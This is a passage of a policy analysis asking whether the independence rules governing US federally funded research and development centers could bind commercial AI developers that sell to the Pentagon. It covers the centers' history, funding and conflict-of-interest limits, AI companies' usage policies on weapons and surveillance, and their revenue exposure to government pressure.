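# Could the independence rules for federally funded defense research centers bind commercial AI developers?

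## What federally funded research centers are and what their rules protect

A federally funded research and development center (FFRDC, or simply "center") is a research organization that a US government agency funds and oversees, and that a university, nonprofit or company runs under special federal rules. RAND, the policy research organization, runs four of them, and MITRE, a nonprofit engineering organization, runs six. Los Alamos, where scientists built the first atomic bombs, and the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, which builds spacecraft for NASA, are also centers. The people who work in the centers are not civil servants, but they see government secrets that ordinary contractors do not, along with the trade secrets of companies that sell to the government. In return, the centers accept limits on what they may sell, whom they may work for and what interests they may hold.

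The companies that build the most capable AI models now sell them to defense and intelligence agencies. Whether the same limits could bind these companies depends a good deal on what the limits are for. Most exist to protect the government from its adviser's commercial interests. Whether any would protect a supplier from its government customer is a separate and probably harder question.

### What makes an organization a center

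The Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), the rulebook for nearly all federal purchasing, defines these centers in *35.017 Federally Funded Research and Development Centers*. A center meets a special, long-term research need that the government's own staff and existing contractors cannot meet "as effectively", and its work is integral to the mission of the agency that pays for it.

To justify a center, an agency has to show only that no company would do the job as well, even if some could do it. The case for a center therefore weakens as private firms get better at its subject. An agency would have trouble justifying a center to build frontier AI models, since the companies that build them are already government contractors and are the best at it.

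A center's sponsor is the agency that funds it and is responsible for its overall use. The parent organization runs the center and may also do other work. A written sponsoring agreement sets out the center's purpose, what happens to its assets if the relationship ends, and whether it may take work from anyone other than the sponsor. The agreement lasts at most five years, and before renewing it, the sponsor must review whether it still needs the center. Core work means the tasks that fit the purpose stated in the agreement.

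A center's parent organization can be a university, a nonprofit or an industrial firm, as long as the center is autonomous or a distinct unit that outsiders can tell apart from the rest of the parent. The Pentagon's rules for its own centers are stricter in a way that matters for AI companies, because Instruction 5000.77 (DoD, 2018) defines a center as a nonprofit unit.

### From wartime laboratories to a regulation

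The model grew out of the Second World War. The government needed physicists and engineers quickly, but its own pay scales and hiring rules made them hard to recruit, so it paid outside organizations to assemble laboratories. Los Alamos and Oak Ridge worked on the atomic bomb. A laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology worked on radar, and Lincoln Laboratory, which the institute still runs for the Pentagon, descends from it. Contractors still run the centers, so many federal restrictions on pay and hiring do not apply, according to *Federally Funded Research and Development Centers (FFRDCs)* (Gallo, 2026), a Congressional Research Service overview for lawmakers.

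Officials called these organizations Federal Contract Research Centers until November 1967, when the chairman of the Federal Council for Science and Technology, which coordinated science policy across the government, sent agencies a memorandum with the present name and a list of criteria. A center had to do or manage research under the government's direction. It had to be a separate corporation or a separate unit of its parent. At least 70% of its money had to come from the government, typically from one agency, with which it had a relationship of about five years or more. The government had to own or pay for most of its facilities, and its budget had to average at least $500,000 a year.

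The 1967 criteria describe an organization that depends on the government for its money, buildings and instructions, but they don't mention conflicts of interest or objective advice. The language about independence now associated with the centers appears in the later rules. In 1984 the Office of Federal Procurement Policy, the White House office for purchasing policy, issued a letter that revised how agencies should govern their centers, and in 1990 it wrote the letter's principles into the FAR. Also in 1984, Congress passed the Competition in Contracting Act, which made open competition the norm for federal contracts but let agencies skip it to establish or maintain an essential research capability at a center.

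Congress has since grown warier of the model. The number of centers peaked at 74 in 1969 and had fallen to about 39 by 1976. Gallo reports that every year since 1993, lawmakers have included a provision in the defense appropriations bill that forbids the Pentagon to establish new centers. As long as Congress keeps renewing that provision, the Pentagon cannot respond to frontier AI by chartering a center for it.

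The regulation is being rewritten. In 2025 the FAR Council, the interagency body that maintains the FAR, began posting replacement text that agencies could adopt as a "deviation" from the codified version. Virtually all agencies have adopted it, according to *FAR Council Issues Second Round of FAR Overhaul Proposed Rules* (Wiley, 2026), a law firm's bulletin for contractors. GSA, the government's central purchasing agency, has told its staff to follow the new text instead of the old. Formal rulemaking came afterwards, and on September 18, 2026, the council published a proposed rule for the part that covers the centers and gave the public a month to comment.

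The replacement text, *FAR Overhaul*, puts the centers' rules in sections 35.401 to 35.409 and keeps most of their substance, including the definition, the special access and the five-year limit. Schwabe's *FAR Part 35* (2025), a law firm's markup of the old text against the new, shows one change in wording that appears to tighten the rules. The old text stated that it was "not the Government's intent" for a center to use its privileged access to compete with the private sector, while the new text states that centers "must not" do so.

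### Forty-one centers

As of February 2026, 12 federal agencies sponsor 41 centers. The Department of Energy has 16 and the Pentagon has 10. The centers did over $31 billion of federally funded research and development in fiscal year 2024, which was 17% of the federal total, up from 5% in 1953. Sandia National Laboratories, which works on nuclear weapons, accounted for nearly $4.6 billion of that, while a center in Texas that advises the Nuclear Regulatory Commission on nuclear waste accounted for $4.4 million.

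The government sorts them into three types. The dollar figures below are sums of the entries in Gallo's list of centers.

| Type | Number | Federal research money, FY2024 | What the centers do | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research and development laboratories | 26 | $27.1 billion | Develop and prototype new technology, then pass it to industry | Lincoln Laboratory |
| Systems engineering and integration centers | 5 | $3.3 billion | Help agencies specify, choose and test complex systems | The Aerospace Corporation's center |
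| Study and analysis centers | 10 | $0.9 billion | Advise on policy, strategy and choices among alternatives | RAND's Project Air Force |

The laboratories account for nearly 90 percent of the centers' spending, and AI developers resemble them most because they also build things. But the rules on objective advice matter most at the other 15 centers, which mainly advise the government on what to buy or do and together spend about $4.2 billion a year. Anyone who wants to apply "the FFRDC model" to AI should specify which kind of center they mean, because concerns about biased advice probably call for different rules than concerns about who controls a powerful technology.

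### Access in exchange for limits

A center gets more access than a normal contract allows to government data, employees and facilities, and to other suppliers' proprietary data. Unlike an ordinary contractor, it also gets work without having to win it in open competition, and it can keep that work for decades. RAND has run Project Air Force since 1946, and the operator of the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory has worked under the same contract since 1964.

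In return, a center must operate in the public interest, disclose its affairs fully to its sponsor, and be free of organizational conflicts of interest, meaning other interests that could bias its advice or give it an unfair edge over competitors. The Pentagon also limits its centers to core work and bars them from doing commercial work, manufacturing products without authority from Congress, or bidding against other organizations for government contracts, except the contract to run a center. The sponsor must approve every task before it is placed under contract.

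The centers get access to suppliers' data in return for limits on their business, and the access depends on the limits. Suppose two companies want to build a satellite for the Air Force, and each submits its designs and costs. The Air Force asks the Aerospace Corporation's center to check both proposals. The check is worth little unless the center's engineers see everything, but the companies will be reluctant to show everything to engineers whose employer might bid for the next satellite or might be selling parts to the other company. The ban on competing makes this access acceptable to the companies.

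The limits cost the parent organization money. According to DoD, a parent that signs a sponsoring agreement "forgoes sources of revenue" that would have covered ordinary business costs, so the department may pay it a fee on top of expenses. Congress also caps the number of staff years that DoD may buy from its centers each year, and defense officials told government auditors in 2018 that demand ran well above the cap.

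Critics have questioned for decades whether the bargain is still worth it, usually because they think private industry has caught up. The Professional Services Council, the trade association for government service contractors, argued in 2012 that private firms do systems engineering as well as the centers or better. It added that a 2009 law reforming weapons purchases had produced a sizable number of private firms free of conflicts of interest. Its members would get the work if the government agreed, so its claims warrant some skepticism. The second claim still matters for AI because, if it is right, an ordinary company can give independent advice without becoming a center.

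The Defense Business Board, a panel of business leaders that advises the Pentagon, took a middle position in 2016. It found that for-profit companies could by then supply most of the technical services that only centers had once offered, but it still saw sound reasons to give centers some of the work. Those reasons, as Gallo quotes them, were avoiding conflicts of interest, access to competitors' confidential information, and deep historical knowledge, and they did not include superior skill. On the board's account, once industry has caught up, the government is largely buying a center's limits and the trust that comes with them.

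In AI, private industry was ahead from the start. The government has enough companies able to build good models, and a developer does not need a center's privileges to build them. The old bargain therefore gives developers little reason to accept a center's limits. A government that wanted those limits would have to offer something else in return or impose them by law.

### AI developers and two kinds of independence

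AI developers have entered defense work as ordinary suppliers. In July 2025 the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office announced agreements with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, worth up to $200 million each. By comparison, RAND's three defense centers together did $157 million of federally funded research in fiscal year 2024, although the AI figure is a ceiling and not a year's spending. These companies differ from the centers in four ways. Their owners want a profit. They sell much the same product to many customers besides the government. They compete with each other for contracts, whereas a center gets its work without competing. And they control capabilities that governments want and cannot easily build themselves, which gives them bargaining power that a center working in government-funded buildings for a single sponsor mostly lacks.

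"Independence" can mean two things here, and a good deal of confusion comes from running them together.

Advice is commercially independent when it is not influenced by the adviser's own interest in selling something. When engineers at the Aerospace Corporation's center tell the Air Force that a satellite design will fail, their advice is independent because neither the center nor its parent has a rival satellite to sell. An AI developer that advised the Pentagon on which AI models to buy would lack this independence, even if its staff were honest.

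Customer independence is the ability to refuse a government customer, or tell it something unwelcome, without ruinous loss. A developer has this independence if it can refuse a defense agency some use of its model and stay in business. Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon in 2026 tested whether it could do so.

The rules strongly protect the centers' independence from commercial interests, but the record on independence from the customer is much more mixed. The Pentagon sponsor approves all of a center's work in advance, grades the center every year on criteria that include "responsiveness", and decides at least every five years whether to recommend keeping it. The sponsoring agreement must also describe a process for reviewing the center's work before publication. A center in that position can surely deliver bad news on a particular study, but it would find it much harder to turn down a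 whole line of work that its sponsor wanted.

Centers do have some protection from pressure by their sponsors. Under the FAR, the long relationship is supposed to help a center keep its "objectivity and independence", and the sponsor is supposed to keep its level of support reasonably steady. A center that expects to exist in twenty years has less to fear from angering one general than a consulting firm whose contract ends in a few months. The Pentagon also lets its centers do some independent research without its explicit direction. But these protections depend on the sponsor's continued goodwill, which a center would risk by saying no.

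The conflict-of-interest rule also appears to be aimed at third parties rather than the sponsor. The Pentagon's definition covers any interest that might diminish an organization's capacity for impartial advice, including one that arises "through a client". Read literally, that would include the center's dependence on its sponsor, which is its biggest client, but the instruction makes no provision for such a conflict. A parent organization that discovers a conflict must report it to the contracting officials and the sponsor, which makes sense only if the danger comes from a third party.

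Worse, the two kinds of independence can conflict. A rule that bars an adviser from commercial work removes a source of bias, but it also removes the income that would let the adviser survive losing the government's business. Having millions of private customers makes it hard for an AI company to give disinterested advice about AI, but also puts it in a fairly good position to refuse a general's demands. Imposing all of a center's rules on the company might improve its advice but leave it less able to resist such demands.

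### Three questions for each rule

To decide whether a given rule could move from the centers to AI developers, it is enough to ask three things about it.

A company could follow some of these rules and remain an AI developer, but not others. A ban on making and selling products would end its business, while a requirement that senior staff declare their shareholdings would be a nuisance at most. Many rules fall between these two, and some that seem unworkable for a whole company may work for a walled-off part of it.

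Someone other than a federally funded research center can nearly always enforce the rules that bind it. The sponsor can refuse to approve a task, demand a plan to fix poor performance, or let the agreement lapse. If it lapses and no other agency takes over the center, the government must phase the center out. A developer's own usage policy, which tells customers what they may not do with a model, is weaker because the company can rewrite it. Even a sincere policy constrains the company only as long as the company chooses to follow it, unless the policy is part of a contract, statute or charter that outsiders can enforce.

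The government's ability to waive independence rules is rarely a serious problem for commercial independence, because those rules protect the government from the adviser's own business interests. An agency that waives a conflict-of-interest rule may be unwise, but it is giving up its own protection. Rules on customer independence are meant to resist pressure from the government itself, so they offer little protection if the government can waive them.

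Under DoD's instruction, a request for an exception to any limit "not rooted in statute" goes to a deputy director inside the department, whose leaders can also amend the instruction itself. The FAR sits a level higher, but the executive branch writes that too, and its agencies were using the 2025 replacement text well before the formal rulemaking began. Only the limits that Congress has written into law, such as the yearly ban on new defense centers, are beyond the Pentagon's control. A rule meant to help an AI company refuse the Pentagon would need a similar basis, such as a statute or an obligation to a third party that the Pentagon has no power to waive.

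## The ban on making and selling products

The Department of Defense (DoD) sets out its ban on making and selling products in two lines of Instruction 5000.77. Paragraph 5.3.e(2) lists what a sponsoring agreement must forbid a center to do, starting with "perform commercial work" and "perform production or manufacturing unless authorized by legislation". DoD appears to have last amended the Instruction in December 2019, with an administrative correction that left both lines unchanged. The Instruction still seems to be in force, because Gallo cited the 2019 version in May 2026 and DoD's web page *Federally Funded Research and Development Centers (FFRDC)* names the Instruction as the one that governs its ten centers.

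The ban on production applies to every agency's centers, but the Pentagon added the ban on commercial work. Under the Federal Acquisition Regulation, a sponsor that establishes a center must ensure that it does no "quantity production or manufacturing" unless legislation authorizes it. The 2025 replacement text, *FAR Overhaul*, keeps that condition. The Federal Acquisition Regulation's *Sponsoring agreements* section lists for-profit organizations among the outside customers that an agency may let its center serve.

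The exception for legislation has real uses. Los Alamos, an Energy Department center, makes plutonium pits, the cores of nuclear warheads, and Congress has set production targets for them in law. A laboratory that makes warhead parts presumably has some reason to favor making more of them. Lawmakers accepted that incentive because no ordinary company could do the work, and they did so in a public statute.

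The ban also does not stop a center from building prototypes. Laboratories such as Lincoln Laboratory build them and hand them to industry, and the word "quantity" in the general regulation leaves room for that. A center may make one radar to test the design, but it may not make five hundred and sell them.

### Why an adviser should not sell what it recommends

An adviser that also makes products has a reason to recommend them. Suppose the Army asks a company that makes radios whether to replace its old ones. The company's interest can affect whether the old radios count as a problem, which frequencies the new ones must cover, how hard the tests are, and how soon anyone admits that the program has failed. This can happen without anyone at the company lying. Disclosing the interest only partly helps. The Army asked because it could not judge the matter itself, so it also cannot judge how far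 to discount the answer.

The classic case is the Aerospace Corporation, which the Air Force set up as a nonprofit in 1960. Missile makers had objected that the company advising the Air Force on their work had merged with a manufacturer.

An earlier Department of Defense management plan for the centers made the same argument in general terms. It stated that because the centers are free of such conflicts, they can help the department in ways that neither industry nor nonprofit contractors "that work for industry" can. So the concern was about who else pays the adviser, and nonprofit status alone did not remove it.

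All of this concerns commercial independence. For customer independence the ban is a cost, since it takes away outside income.

### When the model is both the expertise and the product

Applied as written, the ban on commercial work would require OpenAI to close ChatGPT to the public and stop selling access to businesses, leaving it with government contracts. The Pentagon's July 2025 agreements were worth at most $200 million to each developer, while the leading developers take in billions of dollars a year from private customers. They rely on that revenue, and on investors who expect it to grow, to pay for training.

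The ban on production is harder to apply because it relies on a distinction between designing a product and making copies of it. That distinction is clear for a satellite or a radio, but an AI developer trains a model once, at great expense, and can then copy it for almost nothing. Training looks like building a prototype, which a center may do, and running the model for millions of users looks like quantity production, which a center may not do. But both involve the same model, and there is no separate manufacturing stage where a regulator could draw the line.

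A worse problem is that the ban would destroy the expertise it is meant to keep impartial. Engineers at the Aerospace Corporation can learn a great deal about satellites from other companies' designs and test records, without having a satellite of their own to sell. An AI developer's staff know about the next generation of models largely because they are training it. If they were forbidden to train it, they would stop gaining that knowledge. If the developer were forbidden to sell it, the company would lose the money that pays for training, unless the government replaced it. The government could do that, but it would then be founding its own laboratory, and the existing companies would carry on selling as before.

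Officials can also ask an AI model which AI system their office should buy, a complication that radios never raised. The advice then comes from the product, so no rule about which employees may talk to which customers will cover it.

So the full ban fails for AI developers. Narrower versions might still work.

### No weapons or weapon components

A developer could promise not to build weapons or parts of weapons. Google's decisions in 2026 are a rough example. In February, after an internal ethics review, it withdrew from a $100 million Pentagon prize challenge to build voice-controlled swarms of autonomous drones, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google signs classified Pentagon AI deal but exits $100 million drone swarm*. In April it agreed to let the Pentagon use its Gemini models on classified networks for "any lawful government purpose".

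Google thus refused to build software made only to control weapons, but kept selling a general model that can do much of the same work. The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that US Central Command used Anthropic's models in bombing Iran, including for "target identification". The ban's reach depends largely on whether a model that proposes targets is defined as a weapon component. If it is, the ban covers much of what combat commands want from AI; otherwise, it covers little beyond the software inside drones and missiles.

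OpenAI has tried to settle the question by limiting where its models run. In *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), which uses the Pentagon's secondary name, the company says that it supplies its models only through the cloud and not on "edge devices", meaning computers in the field, such as one aboard a drone. It argues that a fully autonomous weapon would need the model on board. This limit is useful because compliance can be checked, but it would not exclude a cloud model that ranks targets for human officers or one that sends instructions to drones by radio.

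The ban would cost a general-purpose developer very little revenue. If Google had won the entire drone prize, it would have earned a one-time $100 million. A company founded to make autonomous weapons would lose its whole business, so the companies likely to accept the ban are mostly those that had little interest in the work it forbids.

A company that writes the promise into a contract can object when the Pentagon breaks it, but only Congress could impose the rule on all suppliers. Even if Congress did, the rule would do almost nothing to make developers commercially independent, because a developer that builds no weapons still profits whenever the Pentagon buys more AI.

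### No model built only for the military

A developer could instead sell the military only what it sells to everybody else. This could help it stay independent of the military as a customer, because it could keep selling the product to others if the military stopped buying. When the military is the only possible buyer, it can threaten to stop buying and leave the company with a worthless product.

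Some developers have already crossed this line. In 2025, Anthropic announced its Claude Gov models, which it described as built exclusively for US national security customers. The Pentagon has also shown interest in buying models that differ from the public versions. Biddle (2026) reported in *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* that contract documents called for "minimal refusal rates", meaning a model that seldom declines a request. OpenAI and the Pentagon replied that these were drafts released by mistake and that the final contract had no such term. OpenAI has also said that it does not give the Pentagon models with the "guardrails off" or without safety training.

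A ban on military-only models would have to cover safety settings and filters as well as training. Much of what users experience as a model's caution comes from filters, which are separate software that screens what goes in and what comes out. Google's April agreement obliges it to adjust its safety settings and filters at the government's request, according to Built In's *Google Is Deepening Its AI Ties With the Pentagon*. With enough adjustments, the Pentagon could have a quite different product from the public one without any retraining.

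The military has ordinary reasons to want a different version of a model. An analyst who studies enemy munitions, for example, needs one that will discuss explosives. A strict ban on such versions might even backfire if a developer loosened its standard product for everyone to satisfy one customer. A more sensible rule would probably let developers change which subjects a model will discuss but not remove its safeguards, though someone would have to distinguish the two.

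This ban would cost a developer more than the weapons ban. The July 2025 agreements paid for prototypes and for "iterative refinement of frontier AI models" for uses such as intelligence analysis, cybersecurity and autonomous systems, so much of that money would be at risk, though the developer could still sell its ordinary model to the same offices. The ban would be hard to enforce because finding a violation requires comparing the public model with the one on the classified network. Normally only the developer and the Pentagon can see both models, and both may prefer the looser one.

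### No supplying a program the company helped to define

Of the narrower bans, the one closest to the centers' reasoning would let a developer advise the Pentagon on a program or sell to that program, but not both. Federal conflict-of-interest rules already apply a version of this limit to ordinary contractors.

All four developers that signed agreements in July 2025 took on both roles. According to more than 400 pages of contract documents that The Intercept obtained through a lawsuit, each company gives feedback on the department's strategies for adopting frontier AI, and Google agreed to "inform" the department's AI strategy. The companies also agreed to forecast the risks of upcoming models and to join tabletop exercises, which simulate real situations. In return, they could receive the department's plans for future AI adoption and "benchmarks datasets" (collections of test questions)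 for military uses. The Pentagon later made follow-up agreements with Google, OpenAI and xAI to put the resulting tools on classified networks.

A company that has read its customer's plans, and perhaps seen its tests, has an advantage over one that has not, even if it never helps write the requirements. The tests are especially sensitive for AI because a developer can train a model on questions like those it expects on the tests.

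The Pentagon asked because, according to the contracts, the developers have a "clear vision of the next wave" of the technology and can help the department avoid "strategic surprise". Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former OpenAI safety engineer, told The Intercept that the companies' forecasts so far have offered little evidence and have stressed risks that suit them, such as an AI arms race. Both views may be right, since the developers know the most about what is coming and also have the most to gain from how the Pentagon responds.

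A company that had to choose between advising the Pentagon and selling products would nearly always choose to sell, and the Pentagon would lose its best-informed advisers. A company that had already advised would be excluded from the program. In May 2026 the department announced classified agreements with eight companies, according to the *Letter to DoD re AI contracts* (2026) from Senator Warren's office. Three of them were OpenAI, Google and SpaceX, which now includes xAI. A strict rule would have excluded all three because of their earlier contracts, and the Pentagon would have lost some of the strongest models on the market.

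A more practical approach would let developers brief officials on what their models can do and what may come next, but keep them out of writing requirements, testing and scoring. Government staff or an existing center could do that work, and developers would lose no revenue by staying out of it.

Contracting officials can also enforce this ban by excluding a bidder that wrote the specification, and rival bidders have good reason to complain if they don't. But the Pentagon also buys prototypes through special agreements that are exempt from much of the purchasing regulation, and a complaint about one of these may fail unless the agreement itself contains the rule. An agency could also waive the rule, but that would matter little for commercial independence. The rule would not help a developer refuse a Pentagon request.

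### Developers' own limits and how they changed

Without outside rules on weapons, developers have written their own. Google wrote its rules in response to staff protests in 2018 over its contract on Project Maven, in which the Pentagon used AI to analyze drone video as part of choosing targets. Several employees resigned, and the company decided not to renew the contract (Fortune, 2026). That year Google published AI principles listing applications it would not pursue, and promised not to "design or deploy" AI for weapons or surveillance technologies.

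Google removed the list in February 2025. The new text calls for "responsible development and deployment" with "appropriate human oversight", according to SiliconANGLE's *Google quietly changes stance on using AI for weapons or surveillance* (2025). When Love, Solon and Alba asked why, a spokesperson pointed them to a blog post in which the company argued that democracies should lead in AI development (*Google nixes language on weapons in AI principles*, 2025). In July 2025 Google signed its first frontier AI agreement with the Pentagon.

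By April 2026, all that was left of the promise was a sentence in a contract. As The Next Web quotes it, Google's system "should not be used for" mass surveillance at home or autonomous weapons that lack proper human control. "Should not" is weak language for a contract, and Built In reports that the deal gives Google no veto over how the government uses its models. About 600 employees signed a letter against the deal, but this time management went ahead. In *Why I Left Google DeepMind*, Turner, a researcher who fought the deal from inside, writes that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google's AI laboratory, insisted that the principles "haven't changed". That may be literally true of 2026, because the 2025 version was loose enough that Google didn't need to change it again.

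OpenAI has revised its limits more often. Until January 2024 its rules banned "military and warfare" use outright. The company dropped those words but kept a ban on developing weapons, and told The Washington Times (2024) that some national security uses "align with our mission". It was already working with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, on cybersecurity. The changelog in OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) records the January 2024 revision as an update "to be clearer and provide more service-specific guidance", without mentioning that the ban on military use had been removed.

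In February 2026, when OpenAI agreed to deploy its models on classified networks, it announced three red lines: no mass domestic surveillance, no directing of autonomous weapons, and no high-stakes automated decisions. The contract wording it published restricts autonomous weapons less than the red line does. The Pentagon may use the system "for all lawful purposes", and the limit on autonomous weapons applies only where law, regulation or department policy requires human control. The department writes its own policy, so it could in principle relax the limit. OpenAI responds that the contract refers to the laws and policies as they stood at signing. Fixing them at that date would be useful, but in the published passage only the directive on testing such weapons carries a date.

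By July 2026, OpenAI's February red line on weapons had become a standard of judgment. Its *Principles for National Security Partnerships*, published that month, do not rule out targeting uses and state that human judgment "does not require a human decision on every discrete system action". People must set the type of target, the area and the time limit. On a plain reading, this could permit a weapon that selects and attacks targets by itself within those limits. OpenAI maintains that the February restrictions and the July principles are consistent.

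The OpenAI usage policy that took effect on November 20, 2026 still forbids "weapons development, procurement, or use", including conventional weapons. It also lets OpenAI grant chosen partners exceptions case by case, and gives national security work as an example. The weapons ban therefore applies in full to ordinary customers, but for the Pentagon it is closer to a requirement to get OpenAI's approval.

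OpenAI has also tightened a limit. Days after announcing its February deal, it added explicit wording against the surveillance of Americans, including through personal data that the government buys. But the company made this change itself, as it did when it loosened limits, and it could change its limits again. A defense research center cannot exempt itself from the ban on commercial work. The Pentagon can grant it an exception, but allowing it to take on production requires an act of Congress.

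Even a sincere company may not know whether a customer is following its limits. When Bloomberg News asked Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, whether the military had used his company's tools in a strike that killed 120 Iranian schoolchildren, he said he did not know. OpenAI has tried to do better by running its own safety software and placing cleared staff with the customer. It can also terminate the contract if the Pentagon breaks the terms, though that would be a large step to take over a single misuse. Outsiders can do even less. Senator Warren's office complains that the Pentagon has released "no meaningful information about contractual guardrails" in these agreements.

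### Who should set the limits

The Google employees who opposed the April deal cited this lack of visibility. Once a model is on a classified network, harmful uses "may occur without our knowledge or the power to stop them", they wrote in a letter quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Google agrees to deal with Pentagon for AI usage in classified projects*, so the only sure way to prevent them is to refuse classified work. There are other arguments for company limits. The people who train a model know best where it is unreliable. Laws on surveillance and weapons were written before these systems existed, so "any lawful use" includes uses that are lawful only because no legislature has yet considered them. A seller is also normally free to decline a sale.

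OpenAI has made the fullest opposing case. In its July principles, it argues that accountable democratic institutions, not "a small group of private actors", should decide how governments use AI. Unlike companies, governments answer to voters for decisions about force and privacy. *Our approach to government and national security partnerships* (2026) describes OpenAI's role as helping to inform such decisions, "not make them alone". The argument is serious, although a company that sells to the military has an obvious interest in it.

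The disagreement depends partly on how much power a company has when it refuses. Eight companies are cleared for classified networks, so one that declines to help choose targets does not make policy for the country, because the Pentagon can go to a competitor. If every capable developer refused together, or if only one were capable, a refusal would amount to a veto by unelected people, and OpenAI's objection would be much stronger.

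It also depends on whether democratic control is working. If members of Congress cannot find out what the contracts allow, a few executive branch officials are in practice deciding, and an appeal to democracy supports telling Congress more at least as much as it supports deferring to the Pentagon. OpenAI backs legislation on autonomous weapons, domestic surveillance and other high-risk military uses. Such a law would answer the objection that companies have no mandate to set the limits, and it would also bind suppliers that have made no promises.

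## Having one sponsor or many customers

A developer that keeps its own limits on military use has to be able to survive losing a customer that objects to them. The rules for the research centers offer little guidance on this, because they put most of a center's money in the hands of one agency and treat outside income as a distraction or a source of bias. A center therefore lacks the protection of having many clients, which would keep any single one from punishing it for an unwelcome answer.

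### How the rules concentrate a center's money

The 1967 criteria required a center to get at least 70% of its money from the federal government, typically from one agency, so a center with too many private customers would no longer have qualified. The Pentagon now gets much the same result by requiring the sponsor to approve every task in advance. It lets a center work for anyone outside the department only if the work fits the center's core mission and does not harm its defense work. A sponsor has reason to refuse, since engineers lent to another agency are not working for the sponsor. The center has some reason to ask for approval, because Congress's yearly cap on its staff time does not count work for other agencies.

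The Energy Department's rules are looser. Its laboratories may work for other agencies and outside organizations, but at its Office of Science laboratories the department conducts an in-depth review before approving such work beyond a certain amount. Gallo gives the threshold as "20% above" the laboratory's operating budget, which probably means outside work worth more than a fifth of that budget. Reviewers check whether outside work would interfere with the department's own research, not whether the laboratory depends too heavily on the department.

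Critics call this kind of growth "mission creep". Gallo lists it among the issues for Congress and cites complaints from others, including the president of the Professional Services Council, in a letter to the Department of Homeland Security, and a 1995 task force on the Energy Department's laboratories. The task force warned that applying the laboratories' skills to new problems "should not be a license to expand into areas of science and technology" where others already did the work well. These critics fear that a center with many clients will lose its focus or take business from companies. They do not discuss whether having many clients might also make it easier for the center to disagree with its sponsor.

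The limits also apply to a center's parent organization. DoD lets a parent work for public bodies and other nonprofits, but work for profit-making companies "will not normally be authorized" unless the parent is a university. If the sponsor makes an exception, the work must be non-exclusive and must benefit the center's mission. To protect academic freedom, DoD gives universities more room and does not require them to disclose their other activities, although it may end the center if those activities conflict with the center's public purpose. So the Massachusetts Institute of Technology can run Lincoln Laboratory and take research money from industry, while the Aerospace Corporation would normally have to turn that money down.

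Like the ban on commercial work, these limits buy commercial independence at some cost to customer independence.

### What RAND's revenue shows

Some parent organizations have diversified anyway, within the limits. MITRE's six centers serve different parts of the government. According to Gallo's list, they did about $2.4 billion of federally funded research in fiscal year 2024, 60% of it at the Pentagon's center. The Pentagon could hurt MITRE badly but probably could not close it, though all of that money still comes from one government.

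RAND's *How We're Funded*, updated in October 2026, lists $469.7 million in revenue for fiscal year 2025 from more than 380 clients, grantmakers and donors. The table groups RAND's entries.

| Source of RAND's revenue, fiscal year 2025 | Amount | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Defense and national security agencies, including the Army and Air Force | $184.9 million | 39% |
| Other federal agencies | $149.3 million | 32% |
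| Donations and foundations | $91.4 million | 19% |
| State, local and foreign governments | $25.6 million | 5% |
| Other nonprofits, universities and miscellaneous | $15.6 million | 3% |
| Companies | $2.9 million | under 1% |

The mix gives RAND a fair amount of protection from any one department. If the Pentagon stopped buying, RAND would lose about two fifths of its income and have to shrink drastically, but it would still have health research, homeland security work and donors. Gifts also give RAND some freedom to choose its questions, since it uses them for topics that no client has asked about. The tiny share of income from companies is good evidence of commercial independence in general, but weaker evidence for any particular study. For example, RAND's corporate clients in 2025 included a Dutch arm of Microsoft, which a reader of a RAND study on cloud computing might want to know.

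The same figures are weak evidence of independence from the federal government as a whole, which supplies 71% of the total. According to RAND's *Consolidated Financial Statements*, federal agencies provided 92% of its revenue from US contracts and grants in fiscal year 2025, up from 89% a year earlier. The 92% is higher than the 71% because it leaves out gifts and foreign work. Spreading work across departments helps protect against one angry official, but every department answers to the president. In February 2026 President Trump told all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and a similar order against RAND would threaten its survival.

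How long an organization could last without its main customer matters as much as that customer's share of revenue, but a revenue table shows only the share. RAND ended the year with $251 million in net assets free of donor restrictions. That would cover less than six months of its $544 million in yearly expenses, and some of it is tied up in buildings. Donors had also attached conditions to about three quarters of the $97 million in recorded contributions, so RAND could not freely use that money to fill a gap.

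A parent organization's other customers don't make an individual center less dependent on its sponsor. Project Air Force still depends on the Air Force, whatever the health department pays RAND for other work. Revenue tables also can't show whether RAND has ever used its freedom to say no to a sponsor.

### A $200 million agreement beside an $81 billion company

Unlike the federally funded centers, commercial AI developers had millions of private customers before they had many military ones, and the Pentagon's share of their sales looks negligible.

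Take the agreements of July 2025, each worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's ran for two years, so the most it could bring in was about $100 million a year. By October 31, 2026, Anthropic's revenue run rate was about $81 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026). A run rate is roughly what a company would earn in a year if its latest sales continued at the same pace. Dividing one by the other:

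$100 million ÷ $81 billion ≈ 0.12%

That is about 12 cents in every $100. The latest figure for OpenAI is older. CNBC put its annualized revenue at $40 billion in August, according to *太猛！Anthropic年化营收攀升至650亿美元* (2026), a report on the Chinese news site 凤凰网. OpenAI's $200 million is 0.25% of that if it was also spread over two years, and 0.5% if OpenAI earned it all in one. Companies calculate run rates differently, so the comparison between the two developers is loose, but no plausible correction would make either share large.

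The share also changes quickly. Anthropic's revenue run rate was about $9 billion at the end of 2025, according to Free Press Journal's *Anthropic's Revenue Run Rate Tops $65 Billion Ahead Of Expected IPO*, so the same agreement was then worth 1.1% of sales. That share fell ninefold in ten months, although the agreement's terms did not change.

On these numbers, a developer could refuse the Pentagon almost anything if it risked losing only the Pentagon's business. In February 2026 Anthropic refused to drop two limits, on lethal autonomous warfare and on mass surveillance of Americans. Secretary of War Pete Hegseth responded by designating the company a supply chain risk, a formal finding that lets the government exclude a supplier's products on security grounds. The Pentagon also cancelled the agreement. That loss alone would hardly have affected Anthropic, but its executives told the courts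 that the government's actions could cost the company billions.

### Counting what the government can reach

The gap between 0.12% and billions of dollars comes from counting only the sales that the Pentagon makes directly. A better measure of a developer's exposure adds up three kinds of revenue:

Exposure = D + C + G

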